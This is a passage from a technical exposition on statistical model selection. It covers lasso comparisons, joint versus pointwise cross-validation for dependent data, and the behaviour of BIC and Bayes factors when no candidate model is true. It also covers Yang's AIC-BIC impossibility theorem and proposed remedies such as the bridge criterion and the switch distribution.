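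Bayle and colleagues compare two lasso fits whose penalties τ differ only slightly, for example √m and √m + 1. They assume normal noise, independent normal covariates and at least one covariate with a true coefficient of zero. A rough calculation shows what goes wrong:

1. The two estimates of a nonzero coefficient differ by about 1/m, so s² is of order 1/m².
2. The lasso sets a coefficient to zero when its least-squares estimate is below τ/m. For the two fits, these thresholds are about 1/√m from zero and 1/m apart.
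3. The least-squares estimate of a truly zero coefficient is also about 1/√m from zero. Replacing one observation moves it by about 1/m, which carries it across a threshold with probability of order 1/√m.
4. A crossing changes the gap between the two fits by about 1/m, so γ is of order 1/m² times 1/√m.

The ratio mγ/s² is then of order √m, so it grows with the sample size when it should tend to zero. For a single lasso fit, it does tend to zero.

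They confirmed the problem by simulation, using ten-fold cross-validation, ten covariates (six of them useless) and up to 100,000 observations. The intervals for a single lasso fit had about the right coverage, but those for the comparison contained the true difference far less often than they should. Choosing the penalty by a further round of cross-validation did not help. Ridge regression, however, shrinks coefficients smoothly and has no threshold, and its comparisons were stable in the simulations.

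Bayle and colleagues also give an interval for the difference in error that is valid whenever each procedure's own interval is valid. For 95% coverage, the analyst computes a 97.5% interval for each procedure's error. The lower end of the new interval is the first interval's lower end minus the second's upper end, and its upper end is the first's upper end minus the second's lower end. This interval can be much wider than the usual one because it does not account for both procedures tending to do badly on the same test observations. The analyst will therefore often be unable to tell which of two nearly identical procedures has the lower error.

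### Scoring blocks of dependent data

All the results so far assume independent observations. In a time series or a map, neighbouring values resemble each other, and a randomly chosen test observation usually has close neighbours in the training set. Analysts therefore often hold out contiguous blocks, and sometimes discard a buffer around each one. They then have to choose how to score each block as well as its size.

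The pointwise score adds up the log-scores of the individual held-out values, each predicted from the training data alone. The joint score is the log-density of the whole block:

$$\text{pointwise: }\sum_{i\in s}\log p(y_i\mid y_{-s}),\qquad \text{joint: }\log p(y_s\mid y_{-s}),$$

where s is the block and $y_{-s}$ the training data. Suppose a model predicts two values that each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same pointwise score, −2.84. Their joint scores are −1.53 and −11.0, because the model considers it very unlikely that the two values will move in opposite directions.

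Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, tested both scores on simulated time series of 100 observations. Each value depended on the two before it and on two outside variables. Of the two past values, both candidate models used only the most recent. The better model also included one of the outside variables, whose coefficient was ½, and the worse model included neither. They varied the strength of the dependence on past values from none to very strong, and applied ten-fold cross-validation with contiguous blocks to 500 datasets at each strength.

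The two scores did about equally well when the observations were independent. As the dependence increased, the pointwise score chose the worse model more often, while the joint score's error rate changed little. In a simplified version with fixed autoregressive and noise parameters, the pointwise error rate reached almost 100% under the strongest dependence. When the outside variable had a coefficient of 2, errors were rare with either score unless the dependence was very strong.

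Like the marginal likelihood, the joint score in effect predicts the values in a block one at a time, using the earlier values to predict each new one. Each step adds only a little noise, so the outside variable's effect is visible. The pointwise score predicts each value using only data from outside the block. Under the strongest dependence in these simulations, accumulated noise gives the series a long-run variance about 8.6 times that of a single step's noise, which hides a small effect.

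Cooper and colleagues calculated the expected scores from the true distribution, and under strong dependence the pointwise version still favoured the worse model in most datasets, so noisy estimation is not the only problem. They define the better model by its joint score, which gives joint evaluation an advantage, but their better model is also the one that includes a real effect. They suggest that joint scoring may be preferable for selection even when the model will be used to forecast one step ahead.

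As the block grew, the error rate first fell and then rose, because a short block does not capture how the series moves and a long one leaves less data for training. Training only on the past and discarding the future gave a substantially higher error rate because it also left less data for training.

*Joint leave-group-out cross-validation in Bayesian spatial models* (Cooper, Vehtari and Forbes, 2025) reports a similar pattern on a 24 by 24 grid, where each cell's value depended on its neighbours. Each candidate model omitted one of two covariates, whose true coefficients were 1 and 0.9, and the better model kept the stronger covariate. The test blocks ranged from single cells to 8 by 8 squares, with 1,000 datasets per setting. When the dependence parameter (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.5 or less, neither the block size nor the choice between pointwise and joint scoring made much difference.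 At 0.75 or more, larger blocks made pointwise selection less accurate and joint selection moderately more accurate.

When the task was to choose how correlation fades with distance, joint scoring was again more accurate than pointwise scoring, but in most cases its accuracy eventually fell as the blocks grew and the training set shrank. A dozen to a few dozen folds worked well across the simulations, so each test set held only a small share of the data, whereas Shao's test set holds most of it.

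Joint scoring takes more computation, and the fast approximations for LOO tend to fail when whole blocks are left out. For time series, Cooper and colleagues recommend starting with the pointwise score when dependence is weak and moving to the joint score if the result is unclear. Joint scoring does not always change which model is selected. The spatial study also compared 15 models of childhood non-vaccination across 1,156 areas of Australia, using 12 folds. Dependence was strong, at about 0.86, and the joint score separated most pairs of models more clearly relative to its own variability, but both scores selected the same model.

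## What do BIC and Bayes factors select when no candidate is true?

The derivations of BIC and the Bayes factor assume that one candidate is true. When none is, both methods still work well on a fixed list of models if one model is clearly closest to the truth. The difficulties arise when models tie for closest, when the best model on the list keeps getting larger as the sample grows, or when analysts take posterior probabilities literally.

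### One candidate is closest

If 30% of the bus company's buses really are late, the 25% rule's lead in log-likelihood over the 40% rule grows on average by about 0.0152 per journey, the difference between their expected losses. After 10,000 journeys the lead averages 152, with a standard deviation of about 32. On this scale, AIC subtracts 1 for each extra parameter and BIC subtracts half of log n, or 4.6, so neither penalty could change the choice. The posterior probability of the 25% rule tends to one, even though the rule is false.

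When a single candidate on a fixed list is closest to the data-generating distribution in KL divergence, AIC, BIC and Bayes factors all eventually choose it. Its log-likelihood lead over the others grows in proportion to n, while chance variation grows like √n and BIC's penalty like log n. Cross-validation with the log-score also eventually chooses it, provided that the training set grows without limit. Findley (1991), in *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC*, describes this agreement between AIC and BIC for regressions whose long-run fits differ.

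AIC and BIC can also take a very large sample to agree. Of the three polynomials considered earlier, the cubic is closest to the curve eˣ. On average, AIC favours the cubic over the parabola from about 36,000 observations, which is also where the cubic starts to predict better. BIC favours the cubic only from about 430,000. BIC also favours the line over the parabola until n reaches about 1,600, although the parabola predicts better from n = 256. At n = 1,000, the line has an expected excess loss of 0.0059 and the parabola 0.0030.

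### Ties

When two nested candidates are equally close to the truth, the larger model's extra parameters do not bring it any closer, even at their ideal values. This happens, for example, when the data follow eˣ and the candidates are a straight line and the same line plus an unrelated covariate. BIC settles on the smaller model, while AIC keeps choosing the larger one in some samples, as they do when both models are correct.

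*Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* proves a result of this kind for factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many observed variables, such as test scores, by a few unobserved factors. The target is the smallest number of factors that achieves the best normal approximation to the data. The proof assumes a fixed, finite list, independent observations with finite fourth moments, and a larger parameter count for any equally good model with more factors. It also assumes that all the best models share the same best-fitting covariance matrices, and that moving a small distance r away from these costs at least cr² in expected log-likelihood per observation, for some positive c. The argument then has two steps:

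1. A model that is not among the best falls behind in proportion to n, so a penalty of order log n cannot rescue it.
2. A larger model that is among the best can gain only by fitting noise. At distance r, sampling error adds at most Ar√(n log log n) to its log-likelihood, for some A, and the real cost is at least cnr². Its net gain is therefore at most

$$A r\sqrt{n\log\log n}-c\,n r^2\;\le\;\frac{A^2}{4c}\log\log n.$$

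BIC's penalty grows faster than this bound. With probability one, BIC therefore selects the target number of factors in every sufficiently large sample.

The assumption about shared covariance matrices excludes ties between models that are wrong in different ways. The paper illustrates such a tie with data of variance 1 and two candidates, one whose variance is too small and one whose variance is too large. Variances of 0.5 and 2.46, for instance, are equally far from 1 in KL divergence. The first candidate fits better if the sample variance is below 1, and the second fits better if it is above 1. For normal data, the gap in log-likelihood has a standard deviation of about 1.13√n, or 113 at n = 10,000, so BIC's penalty of 4.6 for an extra parameter would hardly matter. Findley notes that in ties like this between regressions, AIC and BIC make the same choice in large samples, and each model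 is chosen half the time.

A criterion needs a penalty that grows faster than √n to find the smaller model in such a tie. Sin and White (1996), in *Information criteria for selecting possibly misspecified parametric models*, proved consistency results for penalized likelihoods in a broad setting, and a later criterion named after them has a penalty of order √n log n. If the penalty were exactly √n log n per parameter, it would be 921 at n = 10,000. With noise variance 1, a standardised covariate would then need a coefficient of about 0.43 to enter a regression, whereas BIC would typically include it at 0.03. That is a large loss of sensitivity for the sake of resolving exact ties between different models, which are probably rare.

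The smaller of two tied models is also not always the better predictor. In one of Findley's examples, observation t has mean a/(2√t) and noise variance 1. One candidate always predicts 0, and the other estimates a constant mean. They tie in the limit because the true mean shrinks to zero, but estimating the constant reduces the total expected squared error over n new observations by a² − 1. With a = 3, AIC selects the constant in about 94% of large samples. BIC selects it in about 62% of samples at n = 1,000, 48% at n = 10,000 and 24% at a million, and this percentage tends to zero as n grows.

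Findley also shows that when the models are wrong, the one with fewer parameters can have the larger estimation error. The data are series of variance 1 in which none of the last three values is correlated with the next one. One candidate predicts from one of these three values, and the other from the remaining two. All the ideal coefficients are zero, so with those coefficients the models would predict equally well. If the series were pure noise, each estimated coefficient would add 1/n to the expected squared error. In one of Findley's series, the single coefficient adds 26.3/n, and the other two together add 5.3/n. BIC still selects the one-coefficient model with probability tending to one, and AIC selects the better, two-coefficient model in only 17% of large samples. Of 1,000 randomly generated series, 577 allowed a comparison in which the smaller model predicted worse.

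*On model selection from a finite family* (2019) addresses this problem for time series. Its criterion uses an estimate of the loss added by estimating the parameters, in place of a parameter count. The criterion is asymptotically efficient on a fixed list of candidates, whether or not the list includes the true model.

### When the best model grows with n

BIC has a more serious weakness when the list contains ever larger models and each one approximates the truth better. Suppose that a model with h terms has a misfit of 1/h² and the noise has variance 1. The expected excess loss is

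$$\frac1{h^2}+\frac hn.$$

The average squared residual is about 1 + 1/h² − h/n, and AIC adds a penalty of 2h/n to it. Apart from the constant 1, AIC therefore minimises the excess loss itself. BIC adds (h log n)/n, so it minimises

$$\frac1{h^2}+(\log n-1)\frac hn.$$

This calculation ignores chance variation, which an expansion in Shao's 1997 paper shows to be relatively small when every candidate is wrong. In the table below, efficiency is the smallest excess loss on the list divided by the excess loss of BIC's choice:

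| n | Terms under AIC | Terms under BIC | BIC's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 7 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 58 | 27 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 126 | 54 | 0.48 |

BIC stops adding terms once the next one would reduce the misfit by less than (log n − 1) times the estimation error it would add. It therefore leaves out many terms that would improve predictions. Its efficiency falls slowly toward zero, in proportion to (log n)^(−2/3). The effect on total error is small. At n = 1,000, the expected squared error on new data is 1.027 for BIC's choice and 1.019 for the best model.

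If the misfit falls exponentially with h, BIC stops only a few terms too early, and the extra loss is of order (log n)/n. But the smallest possible excess loss is of the same order, so by the same formula BIC's efficiency tends to about one half instead of zero.

The moving-average series from the experiments by Ding and colleagues is an example of this. Each value is the current noise minus 0.8 times the previous noise, and adding another past value to an autoregression removes roughly a third of the remaining misfit. Calculated from the exact misfits at n = 500, the best order is 9 and BIC chooses 5, with an efficiency of 0.61. The simulated results below are close to these values.

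Ding and colleagues ran 100 replications at n = 500 for each of three sources, with autoregressions up to order 15 as candidates:

| Source | Average order, AIC | Average order, BIC | Efficiency, AIC | Efficiency, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(3) | 3.95 | 3.01 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Moving average | 9.34 | 5.39 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| AR(10) | 6.99 | 4.02 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The standard errors of the efficiencies are between 0.01 and 0.04, so the differences between AIC and BIC are much too large to be due to chance. AIC's efficiency of 0.77 for the moving average is still well below 1 because asymptotic efficiency holds only in the limit, and 500 observations are not many.

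In the AR(10) case the true model is among the candidates, but BIC does as badly as it does when no candidate is true. The coefficients shrink by 30% with each lag, so the tenth is only about 0.028 in magnitude, while its standard error at n = 500 is about 0.045. Including it improves predictions only when n exceeds about 1,250, and BIC would favour including it, on average, only when n reaches about 10,000.

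A model that grows with the sample can also mislead an analyst who wants an explanation. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, fitted mixtures of normal distributions to samples of 40 to 4,000 velocities from a set of 4,215 galaxies in the Shapley supercluster. As the sample grew, AIC and BIC selected more components, and the posterior distribution of the number of components shifted towards larger values. An astronomer who took each component for a separate cluster of galaxies would find more clusters just by collecting more data.

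They propose choosing the simplest model whose KL divergence is within some tolerance of the smallest on the list. The tolerance can be a share of the best model's improvement over a crude baseline. For eˣ with a constant as the baseline, the straight line achieves 98.4% of the possible improvement, so a tolerance of 5% would select the line at any sample size. The analyst still has to decide how much accuracy to give up, but that decision no longer depends on n.

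### Many groups with few observations each

Shao's many-groups example shows how badly BIC can do when the true model is on the list but its size grows with n. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of 5 observations, and the noise and the group means both have variance 1. The candidates are a common mean, which is wrong and has an expected excess loss of 1.0, and a separate mean for every group, which is true and has an expected excess loss of 0.2.

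If the noise variance is known, separate means reduce $-2\hat\ell$ by about 6,000 on average. They also add 999 parameters, for which the penalty is 1,998 under AIC and about 8,500 under BIC. AIC therefore selects the separate means, and BIC almost always selects the common mean, whose excess loss is five times as large. More generally, separate means predict better when the variance of the group means exceeds 0.2. AIC starts to select them at that variance, LOO at 0.25, and BIC only at about 1.5.

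Adding groups makes this worse, because log n rises while each mean still depends on five observations. Shao shows that with a fixed number of observations per group, BIC's probability of choosing the common mean tends to one even though the groups differ. BIC is consistent here only if the number of observations per group grows faster than log n.

This mistake comes from BIC's approximation to the marginal likelihood, and the Bayes factor itself need not share it. BIC's penalty of log n per parameter assumes that all n observations inform every parameter, but only five inform each group mean. If the prior on the group means is normal with variance 1 around a known centre, the exact penalty is log 6, or about 1.8 per group, instead of 8.5. Separate means improve the fit by about 5 per group, so 2 log B averages about 3,200 in their favour.

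Beran, in a published comment on Shao's paper, considered a signal with as many unknown values as there are observations. The candidates estimate the values up to some point and set the rest to zero. If the signal's average power is at most r times the noise variance, the worst-case expected loss in large samples, in units of the noise variance, is:

- the smaller of r and 1 for AIC
- r for BIC, and for any other criterion whose penalty grows without limit (but more slowly than n)
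- r for estimating every value as zero
- 1 for keeping every observation as it is.

BIC does worst when a strong signal is concentrated in the last value, because a model that includes this value is also penalized for all the earlier ones. This case is extreme, but it shows that BIC's loss can grow without bound as the signal gets stronger, while AIC's cannot.

### Overconfident posterior probabilities

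When the true model is among the candidates and the prior is right, a model with a posterior probability of 95% is true 95% of the time. This no longer holds when no candidate is true, and the posterior probabilities can then be extreme even if the candidates are equally good.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin n times and compares two models, one with a 40% chance of heads and the other with 60%. The log Bayes factor for the 60% model is the number of heads minus the number of tails, multiplied by log 1.5. This difference is typically about √n in size, so the apparent evidence grows with the sample size but is equally likely to favour either model. With equal prior probabilities, one of the models receives a posterior probability above 95% in 48% of samples at n = 100, 94% at n = 10,000 and 99.4% at n = 1,000,000.

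If the true chance of heads is instead 51%, the 60% model is slightly better. The 40% model still receives a posterior probability above 95% in about 18% of samples at n = 100 and 20% at n = 1,000, falling to about 2% at n = 10,000. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, also find that the method can become overconfident before it becomes reliable. They suggest that this may be a major reason Bayesian analyses of molecular sequences give spuriously high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees.

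Oelrich and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, document the same problem in two prominent applications from other fields, one in economics and one in neuroscience. They observe that posterior probabilities often concentrate on one model when other measures of fit or forecasting ability give no strong reason to prefer any one model, and that a moderate change in the data can move the probability to another model.

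Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, study a remedy called bagging. The analyst draws many datasets from the original observations with replacement, computes the posterior model probabilities for each, and averages them. In the fair-coin example with a large sample, most resampled datasets give a probability near 0 or 1, but the favored model often differs between datasets. The averaged probability is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one model or the other receives more than 95% in only about 10% of samples, which makes it easier to notice that the models are tied.

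Posterior probability can even move towards worse models as the sample grows. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated regressions in which the noise variance differed between observations, although the models assumed it was constant. With more data, the posterior concentrated on worse and worse models with ever more terms. They attribute this to how an average of several wrong distributions can be much closer to the truth than any of the distributions in it. A model can then gain posterior probability because it improves the average, even if it would predict badly on its own. So the result for a fixed list with one closest model does not extend automatically to Bayesian regression with many possible terms.

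### When the log-score is the wrong loss

Even when BIC and Bayes factors select the candidate closest in KL divergence, that candidate may not be the one the analyst needs. KL divergence measures loss by the log-score, which penalizes a model very heavily for giving a low probability to an outcome that occurs.

Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, give an example with occasional extreme values. The observations come from two normal distributions with mean 0, 80% from one with standard deviation 1 and 20% from one with standard deviation 10. One candidate is the standard normal distribution, which describes the majority exactly. The other is a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which allows for extreme values but is centred on 3 instead of 0.

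The normal model's expected log-score is better by 2.1 per observation on the 80% but worse by about 45 on the 20%, because it gives values such as 20 or −15 almost no probability. Overall, the t-distribution's expected log-score is better by about 7.4 per observation, so BIC, Bayes factors and LOO with the log-score will all choose it in large samples. But a forecaster who must give a single number and is judged by squared error should prefer the normal model. Its forecast of 0 has an expected squared error of 20.8, compared with 29.8 for the t-distribution's forecast of 3.

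Cross-validation can use squared error directly and would then select the normal model. To evaluate a whole distribution, the paper replaces the log-score with a family of scores in which a parameter β limits the influence of improbable observations. Setting β = 1 gives the log-score. At β = 2, the score for an outcome x is the predictive density at x minus half the integral of the squared density, so an extreme value can lower a model's score by only a limited amount. The normal model then scores best. The paper uses the same score to fit each model and to evaluate it by LOO.

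## Can one method both find a true model and predict best?

BIC finds a true model of fixed size when the list contains one, and AIC predicts about as well as the list allows when it doesn't contain one. An analyst usually doesn't know which situation applies and would like one method that works in both. Arlot and Celisse call this the AIC-BIC dilemma. Such a method exists if "predicts best" means asymptotic efficiency, but it cannot exist if the phrase means limiting the worst-case loss over all possible truths at a given sample size.

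### Two standards of good prediction

Asymptotic efficiency describes a method's performance as n grows with the truth held fixed. The n needed for the method to do well can depend on the truth, and there may be no n large enough for every truth.

Minimax-rate optimality reverses the order. It fixes n, finds the truth under which the method does worst, and asks how fast this worst-case loss shrinks as n grows. Let F be the set of regression functions that might be true, and R(f, ν, n) the expected excess loss of method ν when the truth is f. In their 2018 overview, Ding and colleagues call ν minimax-rate optimal over F if

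$$\sup_{f\in F}R(f,\nu,n)\quad\text{shrinks at the same rate as}\quad \inf_{\hat f}\,\sup_{f\in F}R(f,\hat f,n),$$

where the infimum runs over all estimators, including those that select no model. Only the rate matters, so a method still qualifies if its worst-case loss is always twice the minimum. AIC has this property for many common problems, including the choice of variables in a linear regression and of the number of terms in a polynomial or spline.

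### One weak coefficient

The simplest example has a single standardised covariate with coefficient β and noise of variance σ². One candidate model estimates β and the other sets it to zero. Estimating β gives an expected excess loss of σ²/n, whatever the value of β, while setting it to zero gives an excess loss of β². BIC keeps the coefficient when its estimate is more than √(log n) standard errors from zero, which is 2.63 standard errors at n = 1,000.

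Suppose that β² = σ²(log n)/(2n). At n = 1,000, the true coefficient is 1.86 standard errors from zero, which is below BIC's threshold. BIC drops it in 78% of samples at n = 1,000 and in 86% at n = 1,000,000, and this share tends to one as n grows. Dropping the coefficient adds (log n)/2 times as much expected squared prediction error as estimating it, which is 3.5 times as much at n = 1,000 and 6.9 times as much at n = 1,000,000.

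Slightly larger coefficients are even worse for BIC. The table gives the expected excess loss after selection, in multiples of σ²/n, for a coefficient of zero and for the least favourable coefficient at each sample size:

| Method | β = 0, n = 1,000 | Worst β, n = 1,000 | β = 0, n = 1,000,000 | Worst β, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AIC | 0.57 | 1.65 | 0.57 | 1.65 |
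| BIC | 0.07 | 4.0 | 0.003 | 7.7 |

The least favourable coefficient for BIC is about 0.08σ at n = 1,000. With 10,000 observations, BIC would almost never drop a coefficient of that size, but a smaller one would then be the least favourable. BIC is therefore asymptotically efficient for every fixed β, but its worst-case loss, relative to σ²/n, grows without limit as n increases.

### Yang's theorem

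Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no model selection method is both consistent and minimax-rate optimal for estimating a regression function. Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, work through the proof for one coefficient, which is assumed to be zero or positive:

1. Take any consistent method. If β = 0, its probability of keeping the coefficient must tend to zero.
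2. Among all rules with the same probability of a false inclusion, the most powerful one keeps the coefficient when the estimate is more than some number t of standard errors above zero. Because the probability of a false inclusion tends to zero, t tends to infinity.
3. Let the true coefficient be t/2 standard errors above zero. The most powerful rule drops it with probability tending to one, and the original method drops it at least as often.
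4. Dropping it costs t²/4 times as much as keeping it, and this multiple grows without limit.

The proof relies only on BIC's consistency, so it also applies to Bayes factors and to leave-d-out cross-validation with d/n tending to one. Casella and Consonni add that Bayesian model averaging with subjectively chosen priors also fails to reach the minimax rate.

A lighter penalty slows the growth of the worst-case loss but cannot stop it. The Hannan–Quinn criterion uses a penalty of slightly more than 2 log log n per parameter. This is about the smallest penalty that guarantees a strong form of consistency, in which the method eventually selects the true model and keeps selecting it as n grows. With a penalty of 2.2 log log n, the worst-case loss at a million observations is about 3.4σ²/n, compared with 7.7σ²/n for BIC.

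### The bridge criterion

Yang's theorem does not rule out a method that is asymptotically efficient for every fixed truth, whether or not the true model is on the list. Such a method has to act like BIC when the true model is on the list and like AIC when it is not. Ing proposed a rule of this kind for time series, which Ding and colleagues describe in their 2015 paper on autoregressions. The analyst applies a criterion like BIC at two sample sizes, for example 100 and 10,000. If the criterion selects the same model both times, the analyst keeps that model, and otherwise uses AIC.

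Ding and colleagues' own proposal, the bridge criterion, needs only one sample size. It charges 2M/k for the kth parameter, so the total penalty for an autoregression of order L is

$$2M\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1L\right).$$

In the first version, M is the largest order on the list. With n = 1,000 and orders up to 6, the penalty rises by 6 for the second past value, 4 for the third and 2 for the sixth. BIC's penalty would rise by 6.9 for each of them, and AIC's by 2.

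If the true order is 3, including a fourth past value adds a penalty of M/2. Since M grows with n, this penalty eventually exceeds the improvement in fit that the fourth value can get from noise. The criterion does not underfit in large samples either, because the improvement from a real effect grows in proportion to n and M grows more slowly. If the true order is infinite, the best order rises with n, and the criterion penalizes the last parameters in the list little more than AIC does.

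Ding and colleagues proved that this version is consistent if M grows faster than log log n and more slowly than √n. Efficiency is harder to guarantee because, when the true order is infinite, M has to stay below a limit that depends on how quickly the misfit falls, and the analyst doesn't know that rate. M is also the largest order on the list, so this limit excludes the order that would predict best.

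They therefore recommend first applying AIC to a long list of orders, then using the bridge penalty with a smaller M to choose among the orders up to the one selected by AIC. This two-step method is consistent when the true order is finite and efficient when it is infinite, if M grows faster than log log n but stays below a fixed fraction of L/log L. Here L is now the best order for prediction. For example, M = (log log n)² meets both conditions for large enough n if the misfit falls exponentially with the order or as a power of it. The proof covers autoregressions with normal noise, and assumes that only orders close to the best one can predict almost as well.

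In the autoregression experiments described earlier, the bridge criterion's efficiency was 0.93 for the AR(3), 0.76 for the moving average and 0.67 for the AR(10), in each case within 0.06 of the better of AIC and BIC. The 2018 overview suggests replacing the multiplier 2M with n^(2/3), which is 63 at n = 500. Each of the first ten parameters would then add a larger penalty than it does under BIC. The new multiplier also grows faster than the efficiency theorem allows, so a smaller one is probably safer.

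### The parametricness index

Liu and Yang (2011), in *Parametric or nonparametric?*, try to detect which situation the analyst is in. They start from the model m̂ that BIC or another consistent method selects, and check how much worse things get when it loses one term. With their recommended settings, the score of a model m with p parameters is

$$\mathrm{IC}(m)=\mathrm{RSS}(m)-n\sigma^2+p\,\sigma^2\log n,$$

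where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and σ² is known or estimated. The parametricness index is the smallest value of IC(m′)/IC(m̂) among the models m′ that have one term fewer than m̂.

In the example of 100 observations from a straight line, the expected score is 7.2 for the line and 53.6 for the constant, a ratio of about 7.4. With 10,000 observations, the ratio is about 300. In the earlier example, where a model with h terms has a misfit of 1/h², BIC chooses seven terms at n = 1,000. Dropping one raises the score from 61.8 to 63.2, a ratio of only 1.02. When every term helps a little, the last term BIC includes always improves the score only slightly.

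Liu and Yang proved that the index tends to infinity in typical problems where the list includes a true model, and to one in typical problems where it does not. An analyst can therefore choose any cutoff above one and use BIC when the index is at or above it and AIC when it is below. The selection is then asymptotically efficient in both cases. Liu and Yang suggest 1.6 for nested lists and used 1.2 in simulations with all subsets of variables.

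The conditions exclude the coefficients that Yang's theorem relies on. If the true model grows with the sample, its smallest coefficient should stay roughly above n^(−1/4), in units where the noise variance is 1. At n = 10,000 this threshold is 0.1, but the troublesome coefficient in the example above is about 0.02. The recommended settings can also fail when the misfit falls exponentially, and the score then needs an extra constant.

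In finite samples, the index measures whether one model stands out, not whether a true model is on the list. Liu and Yang simulated datasets of 200 observations and eight variables. When three of the variables mattered, BIC found the true model in 82% of datasets and the median index was 1.51. When all eight had equal, fairly weak effects, BIC found it in 12% and the median index was 1.05. Both problems were M-closed, but Liu and Yang call the second "practically nonparametric". Conversely, a curve that no polynomial on the list could match exactly had a median index of 3.51 when its wavy component was weak and 1.14 when that component was three times as strong.

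### Choosing between AIC and BIC by cross-validation

Another option is to compare AIC and BIC by cross-validation over many splits. The analyst uses each criterion to select and fit a model on the training set, and then applies the criterion with the smaller test error to all n observations.

Zhang and Yang (2015), in *Cross-validation for selecting a model selection procedure*, give conditions under which cross-validation chooses consistently between AIC and BIC. According to Ding and colleagues' overview, the result for regression requires that the training set grow without limit, that the ratio of test set size to training set size also grow without limit, and that some regularity conditions hold. The probability of choosing BIC then tends to one if the true model is among the candidates, and the probability of choosing AIC tends to one if it is not.

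The test set must be this large because, when the list contains a true model, AIC and BIC often select two correct models, one nested in the other. These are hard to tell apart for the same reason as in the cross-validation paradox. The drawback is that the comparison between AIC and BIC applies to the size of the training set rather than the full sample. In the example with misfit 1/h², BIC's efficiency is 0.86 at n = 100 and 0.69 at n = 1,000. An analyst with 1,000 observations who trains on 100 of them will therefore underestimate BIC's disadvantage, and may choose it by chance.

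### The catch-up effect and the switch distribution

van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, explain why Bayesian methods adopt larger models too late. They predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time, using two simple models. One predicts each character from the character before it and the other from the two before it. The second model has many more probabilities to learn, so it does worse at the start. After about 100,000 characters it was 40,000 bits behind in total log-score, but from then on it predicted better. It made up the difference only at about 310,000 characters.

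A Bayes factor compares the models' total scores from the first observation onwards, so it kept favouring the simpler model for about 210,000 characters after the more complex one had become the better predictor. Bayesian model averaging did the same. Over that stretch, the delay made predictions worse by about 0.19 bits per character.

The switch distribution removes most of this delay by putting prior probabilities on sequences of models, such as "use model 1 for the first 100,000 characters and model 2 after that". If π(s) is the prior probability of sequence s and q_s(y) is the probability that this sequence of predictions gives to the data y, then

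$$p_{\mathrm{sw}}(y)=\sum_s \pi(s)\,q_s(y).$$

The sum is at least as large as any single term, so the total log-score is at most −log π(s) worse than that of any sequence s. Even if the best sequence had a prior probability of one in a billion, the loss would be at most 30 bits, while switching at the right time saves 40,000 bits. The analyst selects the model with the highest posterior probability of being in use for the next observation. The computing time is proportional to the number of observations times the number of models.

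van Erven and colleagues proved that this selection is consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those for Bayes factors. They also proved that the predictions reach minimax rates for histograms, for density estimation with exponential families and for some nonparametric regressions. This seems to contradict Yang's theorem, but the loss is different. As Liu and Yang point out, the reconciliation holds for cumulative risk, which adds up the expected losses at every sample size from 1 to n.

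At n = 1,000, a forecaster who drops the weak coefficient has 3.5 times the risk on the next prediction of one who keeps it. But if each has followed the same policy since the first observation, the cumulative risk is 1,000β², or 3.5σ², for dropping it and σ²(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or 7.5σ², for keeping it, because the early estimates were so poor. Cumulative risk is the natural measure for someone who forecasts continually as data arrive. An analyst who fits one final model to a single dataset does not benefit from the smaller early errors, and Yang's theorem still applies.

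### Do worst cases matter?

At every sample size, any consistent method, including the bridge criterion, predicts badly for some values of the coefficients. Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Part of the dispute concerns the oracle property, which the adaptive lasso and some other penalized regressions have. In the limit, such a method selects exactly the right variables and estimates their coefficients as accurately as if the analyst had known those variables in advance.

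Critics reply that this limit is misleading. For any estimator with the oracle property, n times the expected squared error of the coefficients, in the worst case over their possible true values, grows without bound as n grows. Casella and Consonni report a more general argument by Leeb and Pötscher that selecting a model from the data dramatically affects how the estimates behave, even in large samples and with a consistent method. Liu and Yang's simulation with eight weak effects supports this argument. Nominal 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the selected model had been known beforehand, typically contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

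In a comment on Shao's paper, Beran also judged methods by their worst case. BIC's worst-case loss rises with the strength of the signal, while AIC's levels off, so Beran strongly favoured AIC unless the analyst is confident that the signal is very weak relative to the noise. But by this standard AIC does worse than the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks all the estimates towards zero by a common factor instead of selecting a model. If the signal's average power is at most r times the noise variance, the James–Stein estimator's worst-case loss in large samples is r/(r + 1) times the noise variance. At r = 1, this is half of AIC's worst-case loss. Someone who cares only about the worst case therefore has little reason to select a model by either criterion.

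Casella and Consonni defend consistent methods by arguing that the bad cases are pathological. In Yang's proof, the coefficient has to shrink as n grows, at just the rate that keeps it below the method's threshold. If the coefficient were a fixed percentage above the threshold, the method would keep it with probability tending to one. If it shrank like 1/√n, the loss from dropping it would stay within a fixed multiple of the loss from keeping it. They conclude that a method can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal once we exclude these pathological cases.

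At n = 1,000, selection by BIC more than doubles the expected loss, compared with always keeping the coefficient, whenever the true coefficient is between about 1.4 and 4 standard errors from zero. Real effects do not shrink as data accumulate, so they eventually leave this range, but an analyst has only one sample size. A regression with many weak effects could easily have several in the range at that size.

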